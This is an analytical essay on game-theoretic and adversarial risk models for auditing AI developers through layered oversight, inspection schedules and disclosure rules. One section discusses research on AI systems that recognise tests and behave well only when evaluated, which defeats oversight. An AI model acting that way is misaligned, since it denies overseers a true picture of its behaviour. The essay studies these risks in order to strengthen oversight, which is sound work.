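| 0 | 0.271 | 37.2 | 26% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 22.8 | 54% | 44% |
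| 1 | 0.100 | 11.1 | 78% | 70% |

If the layers go from fully independent to fully dependent, the chance of missing each violation rises by less than a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.90, but the number of violations triples. An analyst using a stochastic model would hold the violation rate at 26% and so predict that 23% of developers would violate undetected, when the true figure is 70%.

By the same arithmetic, a developer that stands to gain 20 complies when the layers are independent, but could expect to gain 8 if they all relied on a single test report. It would therefore pay up to 8 to persuade the overseers to rely on one report, in addition to whatever it might spend on swaying them directly.

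A heavier penalty could make up for the lost independence. With D at 0.1, a penalty of 180 would deter a developer with a gain of 20, as long as the overseers kept checking. But a penalty deters a developer only to the extent that it expects to pay, and a small company might go bankrupt rather than pay a fine larger than its assets.

### When the inspections run out

An inspector on a fixed budget may have only a few inspections to spread over a long time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to an inspectee who can violate several times, for example by taking nuclear material in small amounts until there is enough for a bomb. The inspectee can see when the inspector comes, but the inspector finds a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens.

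Suppose an overseer can afford one inspection a year, and a developer can violate in one quarter of its choice. With a gain of 20 and a penalty of 100, von Stengel's solution for a single remaining inspection and n remaining quarters is to inspect with probability

1 / (n + F/g) = 1 / (n + 5)

If the overseer has not inspected before the last quarter, it is certain to inspect then. At the start of the year, the chances of an inspection in each of the four quarters are then 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 6/9. The overseer is most likely to inspect in the last quarter because an early inspection leaves the developer free to violate for the rest of the year.

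Von Stengel finds that if the overseer can commit to this schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains. In the example, the overseer uses its inspection before the last quarter in a third of years, and the developer then violates the rules without risk. The one inspection prevents two-thirds of violations, even though the overseer never catches one.

A fixed number of inspections is therefore a weakness if the developer can count them. Krieger and Avenhaus compare a fixed number with a random number that has a known average, and conclude that the fixed number has no deterrent effect. In the quarterly example, an overseer could inspect each quarter with a probability just above 1/6, regardless of earlier inspections. Violating would then never be worthwhile for the developer, even though the overseer would average only about 0.67 inspections a year. The workload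 would be uneven, with no inspections in about 48% of years and two or more in 13%, so the overseer would need a budget it could carry over between years.

### Audits announced in advance

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy and the other responds after seeing it. In the first inspection example, an overseer that bound itself to inspecting slightly more than one time in six would stop all violations and reduce its average cost from 5 to about 0.83. Without a binding commitment, the policy would fail, because once the developer complied, the overseer would rather save the cost of inspecting. A law that required and funded the inspections would solve this problem.

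Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI Forgetting*, which concerns laws that let people demand the deletion of their personal data. Removing a person's data from a trained AI model tends to make the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it badly. In their game, the company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if any test fails. They prove that audits are more cost-effective if the auditor discloses in advance how many tests it will run.

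This finding is compatible with Burnat and Davidson's earlier simulation, in which a secret audit schedule worked best, because an overseer can publish the probability of an inspection and still draw the dates in secret. The published probability deters violations, and because the dates are secret, the developer can't limit its good behavior to the times when an auditor is due.

Lin and colleagues also found that an auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. A company with more data to delete does so less thoroughly, which makes incomplete deletion easier to detect. An outsider who saw the tests decline might wrongly conclude that the auditor had become lax or been captured by industry.

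### Harm that moves to where auditors see least

Announcing a policy also shows developers where scrutiny is weakest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this for audits that must protect the people whose records they use. Differential privacy protects them by adding random noise to published statistics, so that the statistics reveal little about any one person. More noise gives more privacy but makes the statistics less useful for finding harm. An auditor with a limit on total privacy loss has to decide which statistics to publish accurately and which to follow up.

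The developer sees these decisions and then chooses how much effort to spend on reducing each kind of harm. It minimises the sum of the harm that the audit is likely to expose and the cost of the effort. Burnat and Davidson give an example with three kinds of harm, where society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. All three start at a level of 1.

| Kind of harm | Importance | Harm left if the auditor treats all three equally | Harm left if the auditor favours the first |
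|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Second | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

When the auditor concentrates on the most important harm, the developer does too and largely stops working on the others. Total harm weighted by importance falls from 4.19 to 3.97. Unweighted harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, so whether the policy is an improvement depends on getting the weights right.

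Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's response makes things worse in a symmetric case with two kinds of harm, where the harm that is harder to see matters at least as much as the other. In other cases, the response can help or hurt. They also designed an algorithm that anticipates the developer's response. In simulations with unequal weights, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 13% to 20% compared with an auditor who divided attention according to importance. They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data, and say they don't yet know whether real developers would respond this way.

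The model has a single auditor. If three overseers all read the same noisy statistics, they will all have trouble seeing harm that moves into the noisiest category. They could reduce this shared weakness by dividing the privacy limit differently, so that each has accurate figures on a different kind of harm, and then comparing their findings.

### The tested system as a player

The games so far treat an AI system as something a developer submits for inspection. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) propose treating the system as a player too. This is useful as long as the system behaves as if it takes the test into account when choosing its actions, even if it is not conscious and has no desires.

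Evaluators often use a stochastic model of a system's behaviour, assuming that a harmful tendency will appear at some steady rate and that enough tests will reveal it. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this assumption fails if the system can tell a test from real use and acts as if only the results of real use matter. Good behaviour in the test is then no evidence of good behaviour afterwards, however many tests the evaluators run. If the system can't tell the difference, testing has a real chance of detecting the problem and also limits how much harm an undetected system is likely to do.

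Such a system would be a shared cause of failure in layered oversight that none of the overseers introduced. If every layer relied on tests that the system could recognise, all the layers might miss the same hazard, even if the developer was honest and the overseers worked separately.

Kovařík and colleagues stress that their models are simple illustrations, and warn that results about a model may not hold in reality. They see the models mainly as a way to write out the reasoning behind a safety claim so that others can find its weak assumptions. This is a modest use of game theory, but it doesn't require knowing the right numbers to put in the models.

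### Unknown payoffs

Other uses do require numbers. Krieger and Avenhaus distinguish technical parameters from political ones, and the deterrence condition contains both kinds. Overseers can estimate D by planting hazards, but g and F depend on how much a release is worth to the developer and how much it fears being caught. If g could be anywhere from 10 to 40, and F from 50 to 100, the detection probability needed for deterrence ranges from 0.09 to 0.44. A cautious overseer would aim for 0.44, which would take six independent layers rather than three if each layer detects 10% of violations.

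Kardes and Hall's *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries* (2005) describes research on robust games, in which players choose strategies that allow for uncertainty about payoffs. These methods still require someone to judge how large or small the payoffs could be, and a developer has little reason to reveal those limits.

A model can also misrepresent how the two sides' payoffs are related. In many attack models, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. In a chapter of the book edited by Bier and Azaiez, Guikema notes that minimising the worst possible loss, the standard advice for such games, is generally not the best strategy if the two sides value different things. A model that treated a developer and a regulator as pure opponents would also leave out the cases where both want the hazard found.

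### More than one equilibrium

A game may have several equilibria even when the payoffs are known. Guikema describes an example by Kjell Hausken about an island whose citizens each maintain one section of a dike. If any section fails, the whole island floods. One equilibrium is that everyone maintains their section, and another is that nobody does, because one sound section can't prevent a flood by itself. The model cannot predict which equilibrium will occur.

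Oversight can have two stable outcomes when many developers share one overseer. Suppose an overseer can recognise signs of a violation at any of ten developers but has enough staff to prove only one case a year. If nine developers comply, the tenth can expect the overseer to prove any violation it commits, so it complies too. If all ten violate, each faces only a 10% chance of a penalty, so violating is worth the risk. Both outcomes are equilibria under the same payoffs and with the same overseer, so a record from years of full compliance would not show that all ten could also end up violating.

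In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mainly study people who misreport their circumstances to get benefits or loans. They cautiously assume that whenever an audit policy allows several equilibria, the applicants will end up in the one that is worst for the auditor.

In one of their examples, applicants receive 1 for an honest low claim or 2 for a false high one, and lose 4 if an audit exposes the lie. The expected payoff from lying is 2 − 4p, where p is the probability of an audit, so applicants do better by lying if p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the two choices have equal expected payoffs, and any mixture of honesty and lying is an equilibrium. The auditor's payoff can then be as low as 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 if p is slightly higher. An overseer that inspected at exactly the threshold rate would take a large risk to avoid slightly more frequent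 inspections.

Das and colleagues also show that when the audit budget is too small, universal lying is an equilibrium under every policy. Similarly, if all ten developers violate and there is only one investigation a year, each developer's chance of a penalty is below the 0.167 needed to deter it. With two investigations a year the chance is 0.2, so universal violation is no longer an equilibrium. A second investigator could therefore change the behaviour of all ten developers, even if the investigators had nothing to do once everyone complied.

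### Companies with divided interests

Game models usually treat a company as one player with one set of payoffs. This can be misleading. Before the Challenger launch, for example, Thiokol's engineers continued to oppose a decision that its managers had made on the company's behalf.

A penalty that would deter the company may not deter the manager who makes the decision. Suppose the manager would get a bonus worth 2 for releasing a system on time, but would instead lose 5 personally if overseers discovered a violation. The manager complies only if the detection probability D is at least 2/7, or 0.286. Three independent layers that each detect 10% of violations give a D of 0.271, which is enough to deter the company in the earlier example but not the manager.

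Disagreement inside a company can also help overseers. If there is a 10% chance that an employee will report the violation, independently of what the three layers find, D rises to 0.344 and the manager complies as well. Legal protection for employees who report hazards could therefore have much the same effect as another layer.

Analysts can split an organisation into several players. Kardes and Hall, for example, mention a model in which a government bargains with a terrorist group containing hard-liners and moderates. But each extra player adds unknown payoffs and often more equilibria.

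### How game models have performed in practice

Bier and colleagues, who favour using game theory in security, acknowledge that its models are hard to develop, quantify and validate. Many of the models assume that both sides calculate perfectly and share an understanding of the game. In experiments on standard games such as bargaining, game theory has had only limited success in predicting what people do. Players who meet repeatedly may learn good strategies by trial and error, which makes the theory more plausible for developers than for a terrorist who attacks once.

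For practical use, Bier and colleagues prefer simpler models in which the defender acts first and the attacker then chooses the best response. These models leave out what each side believes about the other's beliefs, but still allow for an attacker who looks for the weakest point. Guikema reports studies of terrorism that give some support to the idea that attackers do this. They suggest that when governments made hijacking harder, for example, terrorists turned to other types of attack, such as assassination.

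Security agencies have used Stackelberg models to plan real patrols. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. In 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule its patrols in the port of Boston. PROTECT models an attacker who tends to choose the better options but sometimes makes mistakes.

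These programs show that agencies can turn a game model into a workable schedule, and that the schedule can be less predictable than one written by hand. They provide much weaker evidence of deterrence. Terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that several quiet years would be likely with or without the program. The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess its patrols, which is more informative, but its members did not face the risks or have the motives of real attackers.

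The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is better evidence that checks can change behaviour, but it did not test the predictions of a particular game. AI overseers could run a more direct test by randomly assigning developers different announced probabilities of inspection. A sharp fall in violations near the predicted threshold would support the model. To count the violations, the overseers would eventually have to examine every system in the trial, including those not inspected before release.

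## Adversarial risk analysis and mixed models

To find an equilibrium, an analyst usually has to assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, or that both share the same beliefs about what those payoffs might be. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic when opponents try to conceal information from each other. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) had proposed an alternative called adversarial risk analysis, which they applied mainly to auctions. The analyst advises only one side and, as in ordinary PRA, assigns a probability to what the other side will do, but calculates it by modelling the opponent's decision.

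### Turning a developer's decision into a probability

Suppose a developer's internal test has found a hazard, and an overseer wants to know how likely the developer is to withhold the result. (All figures for developers and overseers in this section are invented.) As in the deterrence condition for inspections, the developer withholds the result if the expected value of doing so is above zero:

(1 − d) × g − d × F > 0

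By not disclosing, the developer gains g if nobody finds out and loses F if somebody does, both relative to disclosing. It estimates the chance of discovery as d.

The overseer doesn't know any of these three numbers, but can judge a plausible range for each. Suppose g lies between 0 and 50, F between 50 and 150, and d between 0.05 and 0.25, with every value in a range equally likely. A computer draws one value from each range, works out what such a developer would do, and repeats this thousands of times. Four of the draws might be:

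| Gain g | Loss F | Developer's belief d | Value of withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 0.10 | 19.0 | Withhold |
| 12 | 120 | 0.15 | −7.8 | Disclose |
| 40 | 140 | 0.22 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 20 | 60 | 0.20 | 4.0 | Withhold |

Over many draws, the simulated developer withholds the result about 64% of the time, so the overseer uses 0.64 as the probability of withholding. This figure reflects the overseer's uncertainty, even if the developer has already decided.

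An appendix to the National Research Council's report on bioterrorism had used a similar method to analyze a simplified smallpox attack. Payoffs are rarely known, so the method treats them as uncertain and estimates how likely each option is to be the best.

The probability of withholding can change with the rules. If a compulsory register of tests raised the developer's estimate of the chance of discovery to between 0.25 and 0.45, the probability of withholding would fall from 0.64 to 0.12. If overseers then relied on the register and stopped checking it, the developer's estimate might return to its old range, returning the probability of withholding to 0.64.

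These figures assume that the developer always chooses the better option. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption for terrorists because, they say, terrorists tend to use limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. They also say other models of the opponent's choice would fit the same method. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016), for example, does not assume that attackers maximise their expected utility. If the simulated developer picked the worse option in a tenth of draws, the probability of withholding would be 0.61 without the register and 0.20 with it. Allowing for mistakes therefore matters most when the rules seem to deter nearly everyone.

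### How far to follow the opponent's reasoning

The developer's belief about discovery depends on how hard it expects the overseer to look. That expectation may depend on what the developer thinks the overseer expects it to do, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue through these levels only while they have information to add, then end with a noninformative distribution, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

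In one of their examples, the US government has to decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance that any terrorists belong to a class that can analyse the government's decision, and a 20% chance that they belong to another class, about whose reasoning it knows less. After 10,000 simulated decisions for each class, the probability of an attempted hijacking is 0.84 for the first class and 0.39 for the second. The overall probability is

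0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75

Using marshals is then worth 74.0 on the government's scale of payoffs, and not using them is worth 45.9. With these payoffs, using marshals is the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31, so the advice would be the same even if the government were certain that it faced the second class.

The withholding example is much more sensitive. If the overseer had no idea what the developer believed about discovery and let d take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of withholding would be 0.20 instead of 0.64. A noninformative distribution here implies that many developers expect to be caught, so it isn't a neutral choice. Rios and Rios Insua recommend gathering more information when the final distribution affects the advice. An overseer could start by asking former employees how likely they thought outsiders were to discover a withheld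 result.

Modelling the opponent's beliefs can also lead to different advice from an equilibrium analysis. In another example, a defender has split its resources equally between two sites but thinks the attacker believes the first is better protected. An attack fails with a probability equal to the site's share of the resources. If both sides knew the split, the defender should leave it equal, and half of all attacks would fail. Rios and Rios Insua instead advise moving 15% of the total resources from the first site to the second. The attacker sees the move but not the original split, and attacks the second site with probability 0.94. On these figures, about 63% of attacks fail. However, the defender may have misjudged the attacker's beliefs, and an attack on the first site would now fail only 35% of the time.

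### Bioterrorism and container screening

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, proposed a related model for bioterrorism risk, which DHS had studied with event trees. The defender first decides how to prepare, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still determines whether the attacker can carry out the plan, whether anyone detects it, and how much harm it does. The model compares the risk before and after each possible investment in defence. They used notional data, so their results demonstrate the method but don't estimate the real risk.

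According to *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, a Newswise press release about the study, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. The researchers still wanted to use PRA for the adversary's capabilities, the target's weaknesses and the consequences of an attack, but they said "assessing probabilities of attacker decisions will not increase our security".

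This last claim puts them at odds with adversarial risk analysis, which calculates those probabilities. The difference comes from how each method treats the analyst's ignorance. Slides by Rios, also titled *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, describe a 2007 model by Parnell that used a single estimate for each of the terrorist's probabilities and values, and so predicted one attack with certainty. In the withholding example, the average values are a gain of 25, a loss of 100 and a belief of 0.15, which make withholding worth 6.25. An overseer who used only these averages would be certain that the developer would withhold. Using the whole ranges gives a 0.64 probability of withholding, which is the better figure if the overseer's uncertainty is real.

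Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared event trees, decision trees, game theory, combinations of these and other methods on one illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. For each method, they examined the assumptions, the probabilities it required and the level of risk it estimated. They found that estimating how an attacker will choose is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Intelligent adversary models and adversarial risk analysis divide this task into smaller judgments and show how that adaptation changes the risk.

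In an invented example, a smuggler's chance of getting material through is 0.8 at port A and 0.6 at port B. Experts think there is a 70% chance that he will use A, so an event tree gives an overall chance of 0.74. Screening at A would cut his chance there to 0.2. If the analyst keeps the 70% figure, the predicted overall chance falls to 0.32. But a smuggler who knows the success rates would use A before the screening and B afterwards, so the true chance would fall only from 0.8 to 0.6.

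Experts could avoid this error by estimating the smuggler's choice again for every screening plan. With four ports and five plans, they would have to supply 20 probabilities for his choice alone. An analyst who models the decision instead judges what the smuggler wants and what he knows about the screening, and then calculates his choice under each plan. This takes fewer judgments, but a mistake in one of them affects every prediction. For example, a smuggler who hadn't heard about the screening would still use port A.

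### Planning for several possible probabilities

An overseer may be unable to justify even a probability distribution over a developer's gains and beliefs. Robust analysis lets the overseer consider a set of possible probabilities and choose a policy that performs acceptably for all of them. Brown and Cox recommended a version of this for targets that attackers might have investigated before attacking.

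Suppose between 5% and 30% of developers' favourable reports conceal a bad result. The overseer can rerun the tests behind a report at a cost of 10, or accept the report and lose 50 if it conceals a bad result.

| Policy | Average loss if 5% conceal | Average loss if 30% conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every report | 2.5 | 15 |
| Rerun tests for a random 40% | 5.5 | 13 |
| Rerun tests for every report | 10 | 10 |

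Rerunning every test is the most cautious policy because its worst average loss is only 10. But if only 5% of reports conceal something, its average loss per report is 7.5 higher than that of accepting every report. Overseers with limited staff might also have to take time for these reruns from other reviews.

A less cautious rule compares each policy with the best one for the true percentage and picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. Rerunning 40% of the tests is at most 3 worse than the best policy, compared with 5 for accepting every report and 7.5 for rerunning every test. An overseer facing a possible disaster has more reason to choose a rule that limits the worst loss, whereas one handling many minor hazards might accept some risk to save effort.

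Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, applied the cautious rule to defence against biological attacks. Their model divides a limited budget among defences to minimise the greatest risk that an attacker's actions could cause. It doesn't need a probability for each attack, but it assumes the attacker will do as much damage as possible. A developer that wants a quick release rarely has that aim, so planning against the most harmful act could mean spending too much on preventing something the developer has no reason to do.

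An overseer must still use judgment to set the limits of the range, whichever rule it follows. A range of 0% to 100% would justify almost any precaution, while a narrow range could leave out the true value. The table also assumes that developers conceal equally often under all three policies, although more frequent reruns would probably deter some of them. An analyst could use an adversarial model to estimate a separate range for each policy.

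### Adding a contested state to the beta-factor model

Overseers can keep β and still allow for strategic actors. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, consider accidents and attacks together in a motor controller with three communication channels. The system needs two working channels, so its safety depends on how often at least two fail together through accidents, attacks or both. An attacker might secretly disable one channel, leaving the system exposed to an accidental failure of another. Similarly, a developer could mislead one overseer and rely on ordinary mistakes by the rest.

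Gashi and colleagues calculate how likely an attacker is to gain the ability to cause harm if he tries. They leave the question of when he might try to people who gather intelligence about attackers. AI overseers can make the same division by letting c be the share of hazards that are contested, J₀ the joint miss rate in ordinary cases and J₁ the rate in contested ones:

P(joint miss) = (1 − c) × J₀ + c × J₁

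The beta-factor formula supplies J₀. In the earlier record of ordinary and contested cases, J₀ was about 0.0059 and J₁ about 0.060.

| Share of hazards contested | Overall joint miss rate | Share of joint misses from contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0059 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.0086 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.0113 | 53% |
| 25% | 0.0194 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.0330 | 91% |

The overall rate reaches twice the ordinary rate when

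c = J₀ / (J₁ − J₀) = 0.0059 / 0.0541 = 0.11

or when about 11% of hazards are contested. This threshold depends heavily on J₁. If developers could choose the kinds of hazard that every layer tends to miss, as in an earlier example where the joint miss rate was 0.30, only 2% of hazards would have to be contested to double the overall rate. J₁ should therefore be a separate input, because raising β alone could not produce a rate that high.

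Adversarial risk analysis can help estimate c. Suppose developers know about 20% of hazards before review and withhold the evidence with probability 0.64. Then c is 0.2 × 0.64, or 12.8%, and the overall joint miss rate is 0.0128. This calculation treats disclosed hazards as ordinary cases, which is cautious because overseers who know about a hazard should miss it less often. If a test register cut the probability of withholding to 0.12, c would be 2.4% and the joint miss rate 0.0072.

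The register could help less if the developers who still withheld evidence were those best able to exploit the layers' weaknesses. If J₁ rose from 0.060 to 0.30 among them, the overall rate would be 0.0130, slightly higher than without the register. Overseers therefore need to reconsider both J₁ and c when they change the rules.

The model treats all the layers as a single defender facing one developer. Rios and Rios Insua say that adversarial risk analysis still needs to be extended to several defenders or attackers, and that the calculations for large real problems would become intractable. An analyst studying how three overseers respond to each other would need a more detailed model, or would need to make J₀ and J₁ depend on the number of layers.

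### Inputs and ranges

Some inputs to the mixed model can come largely from records or tests, while others depend more on judgment.

| Input | Possible evidence | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and β in ordinary cases | Past misses and planted hazards | Deciding which past cases were ordinary |
| Joint miss rate in contested cases | Tests by teams that try to get hazards past every layer | Whether developers are as skilled and determined as the testers |
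| Share of hazards that developers know about | Internal test records and incident reports | Estimating what the records leave out |
| Probability of withholding | Sales forecasts, penalties, and interviews about the chance of discovery | The ranges and the developer's way of deciding |

The ordinary β has to be estimated from ordinary cases alone. A β estimated from a pooled record already reflects some contested cases, so adding a contested state to the model would count them twice.

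An analyst can report the uncertainty by calculating the result for low and high values of the doubtful inputs. In the withholding example, the probability was 0.20 or 0.64 depending on what the overseer assumed about the developer's beliefs, so c is either 4% or 12.8%. The earlier confidence interval for contested cases allowed J₁ to be between 0.026 and 0.088.

| Share of hazards contested | J₁ = 0.026 | J₁ = 0.060 | J₁ = 0.088 |
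|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0067 | 0.0081 | 0.0092 |
| 12.8% | 0.0085 | 0.0128 | 0.0164 |

The overseer could report a joint miss rate between 0.7% and 1.6%. It should also state separately that the rate would be about 4.4% if 12.8% of hazards were contested and developers could choose hazards that the layers usually miss. Averaging this case into the range would hide the most important assumption.

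In the table, uncertainty about J₁ moves the result from 0.0085 to 0.0164 when 12.8% of hazards are contested, while uncertainty about c moves it less, from 0.0081 to 0.0128, when J₁ is 0.060. This suggests starting with tests by teams that try to defeat every layer, which would probably narrow the range more than further work on developers' motives, unless those motives turned out to be far from what the overseer had assumed.

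### Whether the models only move the guesswork

One objection to these methods is that they replace one guess with several. An expert who can't estimate how often developers withhold results may be no better at estimating the developers' gains and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, citing the game theorist John Harsanyi, report that the main objection to this kind of analysis is the difficulty of assessing an opponent's probabilities. The withholding example supports the objection, since changing one distribution cut the answer by more than two-thirds.

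The usual reply is that a model makes its guesses visible. An expert who just says 0.64 gives others little to check. If the figure comes from separate estimates, a financial analyst can challenge the gain from release, a lawyer can challenge the penalty, and former employees can say whether the developer expected to be caught. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell makes a related argument against assessments in words alone, which she says often mix facts with preferences and don't treat the dependencies among risk factors systematically. Calling each overseer "fairly reliable", for example, leaves those dependencies out.

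This reply is convincing only if somebody checks the guesses. A model with many inputs can look more reliable than it is, and an analyst who wants a reassuring answer can get one by adjusting several inputs slightly. Separate estimates can also share an error. For instance, an expert who trusts developers too much may set the gain too low and the belief in discovery too high.

Overseers can test the predictions by recording them and later checking what developers did. If an overseer gave a 0.64 probability of withholding in each of 50 cases, about 32 developers would be expected to have withheld results. A count of ten would show that the model was badly wrong, provided that investigators could find nearly all the withheld results. They might come close to finding them all in a random sample of cases by examining every internal test record.
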